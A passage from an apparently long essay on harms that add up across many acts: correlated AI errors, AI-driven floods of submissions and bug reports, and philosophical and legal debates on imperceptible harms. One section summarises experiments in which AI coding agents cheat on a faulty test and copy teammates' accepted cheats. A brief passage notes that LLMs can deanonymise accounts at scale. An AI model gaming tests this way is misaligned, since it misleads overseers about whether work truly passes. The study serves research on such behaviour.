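These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, whereas r measures how much more often they fail together than chance would predict. The effect of a shared error also depends on what people ask. If 10,000 people ask one chatbot about unrelated subjects, its errors will be scattered much as independent errors would be, but if they all ask about the same new tax rule, most of them may get the same wrong answer and file the wrong form.

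Shared errors weaken the popular safeguard of having a second model check the first. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often larger when both models came from the same company.

### Agents that copy one another

The tankers contaminated the ice cream before anyone ate it, but AI agents that work together can also pass on a fault after they have started work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, most of them with one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could honestly accept the failure or report the fault, or it could cheat by breaking the rules and writing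 code just to satisfy the faulty test.

Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, each agent could read its teammates' submissions from the previous round and see whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Every agent may be inclined to cheat on some problems, so cheats could cluster even without copying. Vaid therefore also planted cheats and compared agents that differed only in what they saw. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9 to 86 percent for the older gpt-4.1. The starting rate of 44 percent was high partly because these agents had been told that code passing the tests would be accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in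 all 84 cases.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw them also cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20 percent cheated if the record had not yet labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82 percent if it had.

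Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over four rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 submissions broke the rule, so a single cheat does not always spread.

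The experiments cover only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they do not show how often cheating spreads in ordinary use. But they are good evidence that p can depend on what other agents have done. Multiplying the 7 percent for a lone agent by the number of agents in a team could therefore give a total far too low.

### When a shared system is worth the risk

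Standardisation often lowers the average failure rate, because a large producer can afford better equipment and more testing. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues found that firms hired the best workers when they used the latest models from different companies. These models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. Human judges share some errors too. Hedden and Raghavan cite evidence that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents.

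A shared system is also easier to repair. After investigators traced two large salmonella outbreaks to one tomato packer in the southeastern United States, engineers developed an automatic system to chlorinate the water in its washing tank. Tauxe reported in 1997 that no further outbreaks had been linked to tomatoes from that region. Teaching thousands of separate kitchens to wash tomatoes safely would have been much harder. A shared AI model is also easier to repair, as with Google's switch to Gemini 3, although a bad update reaches everyone too. A repair doesn't undo what has already happened. Schwan's could stop its production line in a day, but contaminated ice cream was already in people's freezers.

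If each failure does the same harm however many others there are, correlation has no effect on average harm, and the system with the lower failure rate is better. Correlation matters when the harm per failure rises with the number of failures. Suppose the 100 workshops cause about 100 illnesses a day and the local hospitals can treat 200. The factory causes 1,100 on a bad day and none on other days. If every illness were equally harmful, the factory would be better as long as bad days came less than once in 11 days. But if an untreated illness does ten times the harm of a treated one, a bad day does as much harm as 9,200 treated illnesses:

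200 + 900 × 10 = 9,200

The factory is then better only if bad days happen less often than once every 92 days. Its average failure rate must be below about 0.12 percent, compared with 1 percent for the workshops.

Buyers can often keep most of the benefits of standardisation while separating the parts that are likely to fail together. Hennessy and colleagues recommended dedicated containers for food that will not be pasteurised again, which would have let Schwan's keep its large plant. Four factories with independent supplies would have half the standard deviation of one factory with the same total output. Buying AI models from four companies may reduce variation much less, because the models share so many errors. A company that wants a backup model should check whether it succeeds on the cases where the first one fails.

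## When effort no longer keeps an activity rare

Looking through court files, writing a scientific paper and applying for a job all take time, which limits how often anyone does them. Many institutions have no rule against doing such things a thousand times a month, because until recently hardly anybody could.

### Public facts that were hard to collect

The U.S. Supreme Court considered this kind of limit in a well-known 1989 case, *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee*. Journalists had asked for the FBI's "rap sheet", or criminal history, on a man named Charles Medico. They argued that the events on a rap sheet were already public, so Medico had almost no privacy to lose. The Court disagreed, seeing "a vast difference" between a single computerised summary and the records someone might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country. The government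 called the protection provided by the effort of such a search "practical obscurity".

The ruling covered only what federal agencies must release under the Freedom of Information Act. The scattered records stayed public, and the ruling did not stop anyone else from collecting them once doing so took little effort.

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of publicly available images of faces by scraping, which means using software to copy material from web pages automatically, according to Faegre Drinker's *Decision of the UK Information Commissioners Office Tribunal on Clearview AI* (2025). A person who copied one photo a minute would need more than 8,000 working years to collect a billion. Clearview's customers, mainly police and national security agencies, can submit a photograph and look for matches. The UK regulator fined the company £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal ruled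 for Clearview, but a higher tribunal revived the case in October 2025 and gave the company permission to appeal in December, according to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

People who post something publicly usually expect ordinary visitors. McKenna and Hartzog describe a company that scraped LinkedIn profiles to tell employers which of their staff might soon leave. Any manager could have read one employee's profile, but checking every employee's repeatedly would have taken too long.

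Language models extend this to facts that nobody has written down in one place. Someone who posts under a false name may mention a home town one year and a job the next. A patient investigator could have put the clues together for one account. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) shows that publicly available models can do this for many accounts. The paper argues that AI companies probably cannot block the practice, because each step is an ordinary request to summarise, search or rank.

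Access to data was a limit as well as labour. An essay from O'Reilly retells the story of the American retailer Target, which worked out from a teenager's purchases that she was pregnant and revealed it to her parents by sending advertisements. The essay argues that companies already had the statistics and computers for this in the 1980s but lacked the data, which was spread across thousands of independent shops until national chains replaced them. Easy analysis removes obscurity only when somebody holds the records or can copy them, so keeping databases separate still gives some protection.

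### The sender's cost and the recipient's cost

Clearview needed nothing from the people in its photographs, but somebody has to read an application or a complaint. It therefore matters how much effort it takes the sender to make one more submission and the recipient to deal with it.

Suppose a foundation awards grants of $10,000. An application takes 20 hours to write and two hours to assess, and everyone's time is worth $30 an hour. Applying costs $600, so it is worthwhile only for people with at least a 6 percent chance of success. If AI cuts the writing time to two hours, applying costs $60 and a 0.6 percent chance is enough, but each application still takes two hours to assess.

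The staff have 200 hours a month, enough to spend two hours on each of 100 applications. They used to receive 80. If they now receive 250, the backlog grows by 150 a month. They could keep up by spending only 48 minutes on each application, but they would make more mistakes, which would give weak applications a better chance and encourage more people to send them. Bergstrom and Gross have modelled this feedback for scientific journals, according to *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on AI and scientific evaluation.

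Applicants consider their own $60 cost but ignore the $60 of staff time they use up. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) describes a similar problem on creative platforms, where each producer of cheap AI content ignores the extra searching that content causes for everyone else.

Effort also carried information. When an application took 20 hours, the foundation could assume that anyone who applied thought the idea was worth that much work. Employers used to learn something similar from a carefully tailored job application. In a study of an online market for freelance work, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that AI had weakened this signal and made it harder for employers to identify the stronger workers. Using a model, they estimated that if written applications carried no signal at all, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able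 fifth 14 percent more often. Stronger candidates may still be able to stand out by doing more than AI makes easy, but *The Verification Bottleneck* cites a theoretical study in which this leaves them with a heavier burden.

The old filter was unfair, though. A parent with two jobs might have an excellent idea but not 20 free hours, and someone who writes poor English might need 40 hours to apply. Some of the foundation's 170 extra applications are ones it should have been receiving all along, so getting back to 80 would be the wrong goal.

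### Two papers a month

arXiv, a free online archive, lets researchers post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check each one first. As Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains on the archive's behalf, there used to be a "practical limit" on how fast anyone could produce papers, and moderators restricted the few people who were well above it.

Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They nearly doubled again in the next two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026. Annual growth rose from about 10 percent to 40 percent. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

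Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time. The chair of its editorial advisory council said that a small proportion of authors had been submitting many poor papers, which took up so much of the moderators' time that other people's work could wait for days or weeks (Gault, 2026). arXiv had also seen more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of researchers splitting one study into several articles.

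Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4 percent more than in September, whereas growth of 40 percent a year would have added about 3 percent in a month. One month is weak evidence, since submissions vary with the academic calendar, but there is no sign yet that the cap has reduced the total. The cap limits how much each person submits, but the number of people submitting can still grow, as with small-scale gold miners.

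The cap could still help moderators. If 50 people each sent 20 poor papers a month, the cap would cut their total from 1,000 to 100. That is only about 2 percent of all submissions, but it could be a much larger share of the moderators' work if poor papers take longest to judge. The science blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can get around it by taking turns submitting.

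Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the amount of science people can publish depend on how much time volunteers have. Someone who uses AI and laboratory automation may get from one result to the next in days, and even rejected papers count towards the limit. The cap does hold back unusually productive researchers. But without a cap, the moderators' limited time still delays papers, both for people who submit one a year and for those who submit thirty. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

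### When the extra volume is useful

Moderators can at least reject a worthless paper. A correct report of a software flaw is harder to deal with, because somebody ought to act on it.

The developers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, have received both worthless and useful bug reports produced with AI. Their leader, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5 percent of that year's security reports identified a real vulnerability, and that about 20 percent were worthless AI-generated text. Three or four people examined each report, often for half an hour or more. At three people and half an hour each, the team spent a combined total of about 30 hours reading reports for every vulnerability it confirmed. In early 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports, which removed one reason to send bad ones. Yet a few months earlier, a researcher using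 AI tools had sent curl a long list of suspected bugs, and the developers made dozens of fixes in response.

Bug reports can overwhelm a volunteer software project even when all of them are correct. Suppose the volunteers have 20 hours a week in total and each fix takes five hours, because someone must reproduce the fault, change the code and check that nothing else breaks. They can then fix four flaws a week. If AI tools find ten a week, the backlog grows by six a week, or 312 in a year. Ignoring the reports would not make anyone safer, because the flaws would remain and attackers could find them with the same tools.

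The finder can help by sending a tested repair with each report. If that cuts the volunteers' work to an hour and a half per report, they can deal with 13 flaws a week. Sorting the flaws by danger also helps. If only one in ten is dangerous, the volunteers can fix that one immediately and let the others wait. Both remedies lower the harm from each report without discouraging people from looking for flaws.

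Crawlers, programs that copy one web page after another, put a similar load on machines. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for images and other media had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, largely because of programs collecting material for AI. Bots accounted for about 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of the traffic that was most expensive to serve. This is because crawlers also request obscure pages, which have to come from Wikimedia's main data centres, while people tend to read the same popular pages, which it stores on servers near them.

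Free websites with no limit on reading worked well when readers were people, who can open only so many pages in an hour. McKenna and Hartzog note that continuous scraping can crash a small site's server. The copying may still be useful, for example if it makes an AI system more accurate. A site can reduce the load by offering all its pages as one file, so that a crawler doesn't have to request each page separately. This doesn't help if the crawler's operator ignores the file, and it doesn't compensate a site that loses visitors because an AI system now answers their questions.

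### Who loses under each response

More publishers are capping submissions. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) reports that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* introduced an annual submission quota in July 2026 after its submissions tripled in a year. Some authors had sent it four to six papers within a week or two. A public administration journal will allow each author three submissions a year from 2027, with no more than two rejected before review.

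The same paper argues that a quota can improve quality as well as reduce volume. An author with six manuscripts usually has some idea which are best. If the author can submit only two, sending a weak one means giving up a better one, so the author does some of the sorting for the journal. The journal doesn't have to detect AI use or charge a fee. However, a quota hurts an author with six good papers most, and it doesn't stop anyone from submitting two bad ones.

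Under a cap, authors can also put more into each submission. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) predicts that people who use AI will send longer and more complicated documents, because this takes them little effort. Three short papers might become one paper three times as long, which could take a reviewer just as much time. People who write without AI would find it harder to do the same. The shift should be slower in fields such as clinical trials, where much of the work is physical.

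A fee raises the sender's cost directly. The foundation could charge $540, which would bring the cost of applying back to $600 and deter everyone with less than a 6 percent chance. Unlike 20 hours of writing, the $540 would also help the foundation by paying for 18 hours of assessment. A $60 fee would cover the two hours of assessment each application needs, so the foundation could hire more staff as volume grew. *The Verification Bottleneck* cites a model by Lopez-Lira and Seyfi in which well-chosen fees prevent the losses from an AI-driven rise in submissions.

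But $60 is much harder for a student in a poor country to pay than for a university. A deposit that the foundation returns for every serious application would be fairer, although staff would have to decide which ones were serious. Charging people to report software flaws would be a mistake, because they are doing the project a favour and many would stop.

Caps also need some kind of identity check, or one person could open 50 accounts. In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, according to Gault. Previously an academic email address had been enough. Newcomers without contacts lose most from this rule, however good their work. Identity checks elsewhere can deter people with a good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee reporting a fault in their employer's product.

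Readers may favour familiar names even without a formal rule. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers who can ignore a paper, spend effort checking it, or trust it unchecked. When writing a paper takes less effort than checking one, these readers use reputation to decide which papers get their attention. AI may therefore help an unknown author write a good paper without helping readers find it.

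AI screening is meant to reduce the recipient's work. Suppose the foundation's AI filter removes 40 percent of its 250 applications. Staff still receive 150, which is more than they can assess. If applications then rise to 300, staff receive 180. According to *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), AI shortens the wait at journals only if it saves more work than the additional submissions create.

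A good filter can also discourage people from applying. Someone with a 1 percent chance of winning $10,000 gains on average by spending $60 to apply. If the filter stops nine out of ten such applications, the chance falls to 0.1 percent and applying is no longer worthwhile. This works best for applications with obvious faults. A technically sound paper that adds almost nothing will pass a test for errors, so a person still has to judge whether it matters.

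*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) provides some evidence on how much work screening can save, from a study of 153 idea contests with more than 74,000 submissions. By combining ratings from human experts and a language model, researchers could find every finalist while reviewing 28.4 percent fewer entries than they would by sorting on the experts' average score. At that rate, the same reviewers could handle 40 percent more entries, about one year's growth at arXiv's recent pace. Most of the gain came from weighting the human ratings better, not from the language model.

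Screening can do the most damage to people whose work is unusual but correct. *AI-Augmented Research* warns that if many journals use the same model and it favours papers that agree with the existing literature, it may reject papers that could have shown the literature was wrong.

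## Whether an imperceptible harm is wrong to cause

A driver who used leaded petrol made no difference that any child would notice, but millions of drivers together did great harm. Philosophers disagree about whether a person in this position does anything wrong and, if so, why.

### The Harmless Torturers

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. In the "Bad Old Days", each torturer turns the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. The victim starts in mild pain and ends up in severe pain, but can't notice the effect of any single turn. In the later case, which Parfit called the Harmless Torturers, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

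Drops of Water has the same structure, with a benefit in place of a harm. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, intensely thirsty. A thousand other people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, and the water will be divided equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to notice if he is already getting a tenth of a pint. Together, the pints would greatly relieve the men's thirst.

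Here is an argument that a Harmless Torturer does nothing wrong, at least as far as effects go:

1. An act can be wrong because of its effects only if it makes somebody worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. The only effect that matters here is pain, and a pain can't get worse if the person in pain could not notice any difference.
3. No victim could notice the difference that one press of the button makes.
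4. So one press makes nobody worse off, and it is not wrong because of its effects.

The same reasoning implies that nobody has a reason to pour a pint into the cart once it holds a hundred. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, calls this the inefficacy argument. The argument leaves open whether the torturers act wrongly for some other reason, such as cruelty. But people who pollute or overfish usually intend no cruelty, so whether they act wrongly depends more on the effects of what they do.

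Parfit showed that premise 2 leads to an absurd conclusion if "at least as bad as" carries over from each step to the next. Suppose the cart holds 100 pints. By premise 2, the men's pain with 101 pints is at least as bad as with 100, their pain with 102 is at least as bad as with 101, and so on up to 1,000. It would follow that a man who drinks a full pint is in at least as much pain as one who drinks a tenth of a pint. So either premise 2 is false or the relation does not carry over.

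Parfit rejected premise 2. People make small mistakes when they report other experiences, and he saw no reason why they could not also mind a pain slightly more without being able to tell. On this view, each Harmless Torturer adds a little to the suffering of a thousand people, and the total is as much as he caused when he tortured one person. Someone who keeps premise 2 must accept that a thousand turns can make a pain far worse although no single turn makes it worse. Even then, it would be a mistake to judge each turn only by its own effect.

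### What people do together

Parfit preferred to reject premise 1. On his view, an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither shooter makes a difference, given what the other does, so premise 1 would excuse both. Parfit thought it obvious that both act wrongly, because together they kill someone. Likewise, each Harmless Torturer knows he belongs to a group that inflicts severe pain.

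Parfit had a tactical reason for preferring the appeal to groups. Suppose that only one torturer comes to work one morning, when the victims are already in considerable pain from natural causes, and he presses the button once. Parfit was inclined to think this wrong but knew many people who disagreed. By appealing to groups, he could condemn the thousand torturers without having to settle whether the single torturer acts wrongly.

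But the appeal to groups needs a limit. Someone who arrives with a pint when the cart is full has no reason to add it, since it would overflow. Parfit therefore said that nobody has a moral reason to join a group that is, or would become, too large. A group is too large if some of its members could have held back without reducing the benefit. For anyone who still accepts premise 2, this limit excuses far too much. Once the cart holds more than 100 pints, one pint fewer never makes the men's thirst worse, so the group is always too large. Parfit noticed a similar difficulty in his rule for the torturers and said it needed a complicated qualification, which he left out.

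Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, gives another reason to doubt that taking part in a group can be what matters. Three walkers meet two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One walker has $5, another has $10 and the third has a quarter. The first two can buy three bars with their $15, and the quarter would not buy a fourth. The third walker would take part in feeding the hikers by adding the quarter, but this seems to be no moral reason to add it. And if taking part were enough, it would be enough for someone with a pint of water to pour one drop into the cart and keep the rest. Nefsky concludes that a good answer has to show how a contribution could help.

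### A small chance of a large harm

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) defends consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong only because of its results. He thinks the appeal to groups is unnecessary if people consider the harm they risk as well as the harm they are sure to do.

The main example is a shop that sells chickens from factory farms. Kagan assumes that a chicken suffers more than its buyer enjoys eating it. The butcher doesn't pay attention to every sale but orders another crate of 25 each time 25 chickens have gone. A purchase therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the farm to raise 25 more chickens:

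1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken

The expected harm is the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken for every chicken sold. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a crate of 100 would make the chance a quarter as large and the harm four times as large.

Kagan shows that a buyer makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, whether or not they are the 25th to buy. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken that day, any one of them could have prevented the order by not buying. If 67 people buy one, the shop orders two crates, as it would have done with 66 buyers, so nobody makes a difference, including the 50th buyer. A buyer who has no idea of the total should put the chance of making a difference at 1 in 25. A buyer who knew that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken could expect to do no harm, and Kagan accepts that a consequentialist would then have no objection.

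Parfit had used similar reasoning about voting. He put the chance that a voter in a large, closely contested state would decide a US presidential election at about one in 100 million, when the country had 200 million people. If the better candidate's victory were worth $100 to the average American (an invented figure), the expected benefit of one vote would be $200.

### When the chance is far below average

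People often know more about total sales than Kagan's buyer does. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, imagines a man called Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month. He always sells between 14,000 and 16,000 and lets a neighbour have the rest cheaply to burn. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A purchase would add one shirt on average if it had a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering those 5,000 extra shirts, but the real chance is close to zero because sales never come near 18,001. If sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, a purchase adds less than a millionth of a shirt on average.

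Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain similar buffers at every stage. Shops and wholesalers always have some meat that goes out of date and ends up as dog food or animal feed. Ranchers who lease grazing land from the government tend to raise as many cattle as their permits allow, so a tiny change in the price of beef would hardly affect how many they raise. The buffers don't have to be large, as long as people can rely on them.

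The objection shows that Kagan's arithmetic doesn't hold automatically, but not that the expected harm is usually near zero. Knowing more can also raise the estimate. If Richard's sales averaged 18,000 with the same spread, a purchase would have about a 1 in 1,250 chance of triggering the larger print run and would add four shirts on average.

The T-shirt example also depends on Richard starting afresh every month, and Budolfson stipulates that the shirts fall apart before they can go on sale again. In a shop that keeps its unsold stock, an extra sale today brings every later order forward by one sale. Over several years nobody can predict whether total sales will be just above or just below a multiple of 25, so the chance returns to about 1 in 25. Fresh meat falls between these cases, because shops throw out what they don't sell but also use past sales to decide how much to order. The expected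 harm of buying a chicken therefore depends on how producers respond to sales, which is an empirical question.

### Whether a single drop can matter

Kagan's calculation works only if some single act can trigger a noticeable harm, and no act seems to do so in the Harmless Torturers case. If no turn of the switch makes a noticeable difference, each turn has zero chance of causing noticeable harm.

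Kagan replies that such a case is impossible. Suppose someone asks a victim "are you in pain?" at every setting from 0 to 1,000. The answer is "no" at 0 and "yes" at 1,000, so it must change somewhere, and at that point two neighbouring settings must feel different. The difference could be slight: the victim might report mild discomfort 11 times out of 100 instead of ten. A victim who compared the two settings directly might miss it, but might still notice that only one of them feels the same as no current.

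Barnett's *No Free Lunch* summarises a 2011 article in which Nefsky criticises this argument. Without the victim's answers, the argument is only that if no turn makes the pain worse, a thousand turns can't either. This resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Many people doubt that there is an exact grain whose removal ends the heap, so Kagan can't simply assume that there is an exact turn at which the pain gets worse. The victim's answers do have to change at an exact point, but Nefsky asks why they should be a perfect guide to what the victim feels. Someone who is unsure whether a sensation counts as pain might change their answer even though the sensation stays the same.

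Barnett offers another argument that tiny contributions matter, one that doesn't rely on what people report or on a long chain of small steps. Ten thousand thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one on each step. The canteen on the first step holds one drop of water, the second holds two, and so on up to a full pint of 10,000 drops at the top. The traveller at the bottom suggests that she go to the top while everyone else moves down one step. If a single drop never affects anyone's suffering, she gains almost a pint and nobody else suffers more, so total suffering should fall.

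But there is still one traveller on each step, with the same canteens as before. If the travellers are all alike, the total can't have changed, so the other 9,999 must have lost something between them. This means at least some drops matter. If their losses exactly cancel her gain, each of them loses, on average, 1/9,999 of what she gains.

The argument leaves open the possibility that most drops do nothing and a few make a clear difference. In that case, someone who doesn't know which drops matter can reason as Kagan's buyer does, and should expect a drop to do about the average amount of good. Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021), in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, strengthen Barnett's argument but also suggest how an opponent could resist it. The opponent has to deny the very plausible claim that total suffering falls when one person suffers much less and nobody suffers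 more.

### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own solution works even if no single pint makes a difference. Her doctoral thesis, *The Morality of Collective Harm*, rejects the assumption that a person can help to bring about an outcome only by making a difference to it. In an online essay in *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky (2016) describes a Clinton supporter who knows that her vote will almost certainly not decide the election, yet thinks of it as real progress towards a Clinton victory. Nefsky thinks people who see their votes this way are getting something right.

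On this account, an act can help if it could be part of what causes the outcome and if, at the time, the outcome might still not happen, partly because too few people act this way. Pouring in a pint can therefore help while nobody knows whether the cart will get enough water, but not if a reliable machine will fill the cart whatever people do. Unlike a theory based only on taking part, this account explains why people have a stronger reason to act while the outcome is still open.

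In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo objects to this solution. One worry is that if the men will be just as thirsty without a particular pint, its owner may reasonably ask why it matters whether pouring it in counts as helping. Barnett's argument avoids this worry for Drops of Water, because it implies that some drops do relieve thirst. Nefsky's account may be more useful for cases like Budolfson's, where a buffer makes it extremely unlikely that one purchase will change anything. Even there, it gives no reason to avoid buying unless enough people might stop buying to change what producers do.

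### One producer and many acts

Parfit thought ordinary morality works best in small communities, where anyone who does a lot of harm must seriously affect some particular person, who can then complain. In a large society, someone can do as much total harm without giving anyone grounds for a serious complaint.

The torturer in the Bad Old Days has no such excuse. The effect of each turn of his switch is as hard to notice as that of a Harmless Torturer's button press, but he makes all thousand turns on the same victim. Premise 3 is therefore true of each turn but not of the thousand turns together. We can see that he harms his victim without deciding whether pain can get imperceptibly worse or what makes someone a member of a group.

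A factory owner is usually in the same position. Suppose a factory makes 50 million units a year, and each adds an undetectable trace of soot to the air of a nearby village. The owner chooses a process and a volume, and that choice produces a year's worth of soot, which the villagers can see. An owner who considered each unit separately would miss this, concluding every time that the unit made no difference. The owner can also prevent all of the soot alone, whereas a Harmless Torturer who stays at home leaves the victims in almost the same pain.

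Buffers also protect a large producer or buyer much less than a small one. If a restaurant chain buys 2,500 chickens from Kagan's shop, the shop will order exactly 100 more crates than it otherwise would. If one customer buys 5,000 T-shirts in a month when other people buy 15,000, Richard will print the larger run.

The same puzzle arises when the producer is only one of many. Kagan describes thousands of factories with chimneys so tall that nobody breathes in more than one molecule of poison from any one of them. Many people fall ill, but each owner can say that one molecule more or less makes no difference to anyone's health. These owners are in the same position as the Harmless Torturers, however many units each makes.

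It also returns when one producer spreads the harm so thinly that nobody could notice the effect of even the whole year's output. This is the case of the single torturer, which Parfit found that people disagreed about. Such a producer can't rely much on Premise 2, though, because it is about pain. A child who loses a few IQ points to lead is worse off whether or not anyone notices. Parfit also pointed out that a dose of radiation nobody can feel may cause a cancer that kills someone years later.

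A separate question is whether tiny but real losses can add up to outweigh a large benefit. In another of Parfit's examples, a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus delays a thousand people by two seconds each, or 33 minutes in total. Parfit thought it wrong to impose such a loss to save oneself much less time. Barnett discusses the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's opposing view that a very weak claim may not count at all against a much stronger one. The two views can conflict whether one person causes all the delays or a thousand people cause one each.

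## Why small costs go unpaid, and rules that add them up

Someone who does a large amount of harm in tiny pieces may have no financial reason to stop, even if doing it is wrong. The factory that does one cent of harm on each of 50 million units a year does $500,000 of harm in total, and a $50,000 device could prevent all of it. If the harm falls on 500,000 residents, each loses $1 a year. The device would save them ten times what it costs, but probably nobody will buy it.

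### Too many victims to bargain or sue

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that if bargaining cost nothing, people would agree on the cheapest solution regardless of who was legally liable. If a single neighbour bore the whole $500,000 loss, that neighbour could offer the owner $100,000 to install the device, and both would gain.

With 500,000 neighbours, each would have to contribute only ten cents. But finding them all, explaining the plan and collecting the money might cost $2 a person, or $1 million in total, more than the harm. Each neighbour also does best by letting the others pay. Coase expected this problem, and thought government regulation was particularly likely to help with smoke because smoke usually affects so many people.

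The outcome therefore depends on who has the legal right. If the residents could jointly enforce a right to clean air, the owner would install the device, since it costs less than compensating them. If the device cost $2 million, it would be cheaper to keep producing and pay the residents $500,000. But the owner would need all 500,000 residents to sign, and any of them could hold out for more money.

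A right that each resident has to enforce alone is worth very little. Nobody pays a $50 court fee to recover $1, and anyone who did would also have to prove that this factory caused the loss. A class action partly solves this by letting a few people sue on behalf of everyone. If the case costs $200,000 and recovers $500,000, 60 cents is left for each resident, and sending out the payments could use up most of that. Such class actions compensate people badly, but they can still change what the owner does, because the device costs less than losing the case.

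US courts once had a stricter rule for small polluters. *Cumulative Impacts* (Montague, 2009) describes research by Joseph Guth, a lawyer and biochemist, on the history of US liability law. In the 18th and 19th centuries, people who damaged a neighbour's property were liable however useful their business was. Businesses that each put a little waste into a river could be liable for the state of the whole river. Modern negligence and nuisance law instead weighs an activity's harm against its usefulness, and the victim has to prove that the harm was unreasonable.

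Guth argues that if regulators test each activity separately in this way, the total harm can grow without limit. One example is a 1991 estimate by two researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory of the cancer risk from 11 industrial chemicals that had spread around the world. The combined lifetime risk was one in 1,000, or an average of one in 11,000 per chemical. US regulators have often accepted a risk of up to one in 10,000, so a typical chemical on the list could have passed. Yet a risk of one in 1,000 means about 5 million cancers in a population of 5 billion. (Such estimates are usually cautious, so the true number may be much lower.)

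Guth goes too far in concluding that governments should stop using cost-benefit analysis to justify individual impacts. On the river that can absorb 100 kilograms of waste a day, estimating the damage from the next kilogram gives the right answer, which is none for the hundredth and $5 for the 101st. The mistake is to assess every kilogram as if the river were clean. Guth's complaint about the burden of proof is stronger, because regulators often don't know how much waste a river already carries, and missing information favours the polluter.

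### Outcomes that nobody chose

Lawful decisions sometimes add up to a bad outcome. In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn called this "the tyranny of small decisions" and described how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger trains as people switched to cars, buses and planes. Odum (1982) retells the story in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* and says that most residents would have preferred to keep the trains. But they only decided how to make their next trip, and never made a decision about the railway as a whole.

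Suppose the line loses $150,000 a year, and 20,000 residents would each pay $10 a year to have a train available when snow closes the roads. Keeping the line is worth $200,000 a year to them, so it should stay open. But the railway can charge only for tickets, and people who take the train twice a winter don't buy enough of them to cover the loss.

The decline can also reinforce itself. Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* explains that unprofitable railways found it harder to attract new capital and good managers, so the service deteriorated and people had even more reason to drive.

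But people may say they want to keep a train they would not pay for. If the residents valued the line at only $5 a year each, it would be worth $100,000 a year to them and closing it would be right. Odum gives no such figures for Ithaca, so the example shows how a town could lose something worth keeping, but not that Ithaca did.

Odum, an environmental scientist, applied Kahn's idea to coastal marshes. Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their marshes between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of separate decisions about small tracts. In the Florida Everglades, people added drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells one at a time. Less water then reached the national park, which made droughts worse and fires hotter.

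An official who considers one permit at a time can easily miss this. If a county has 1,000 hectares of marsh and issues 25 permits a year for one hectare each, every permit removes only 0.1 percent of the original marsh, but half the marsh is gone in 20 years. Odum wanted higher levels of government to set limits on such decisions, but admitted that their agencies often got caught up in red tape and left the decisions to the lower levels. In this case, the county could decide how much marsh to keep and stop issuing permits when it reached that amount.

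### How different rules add up the units

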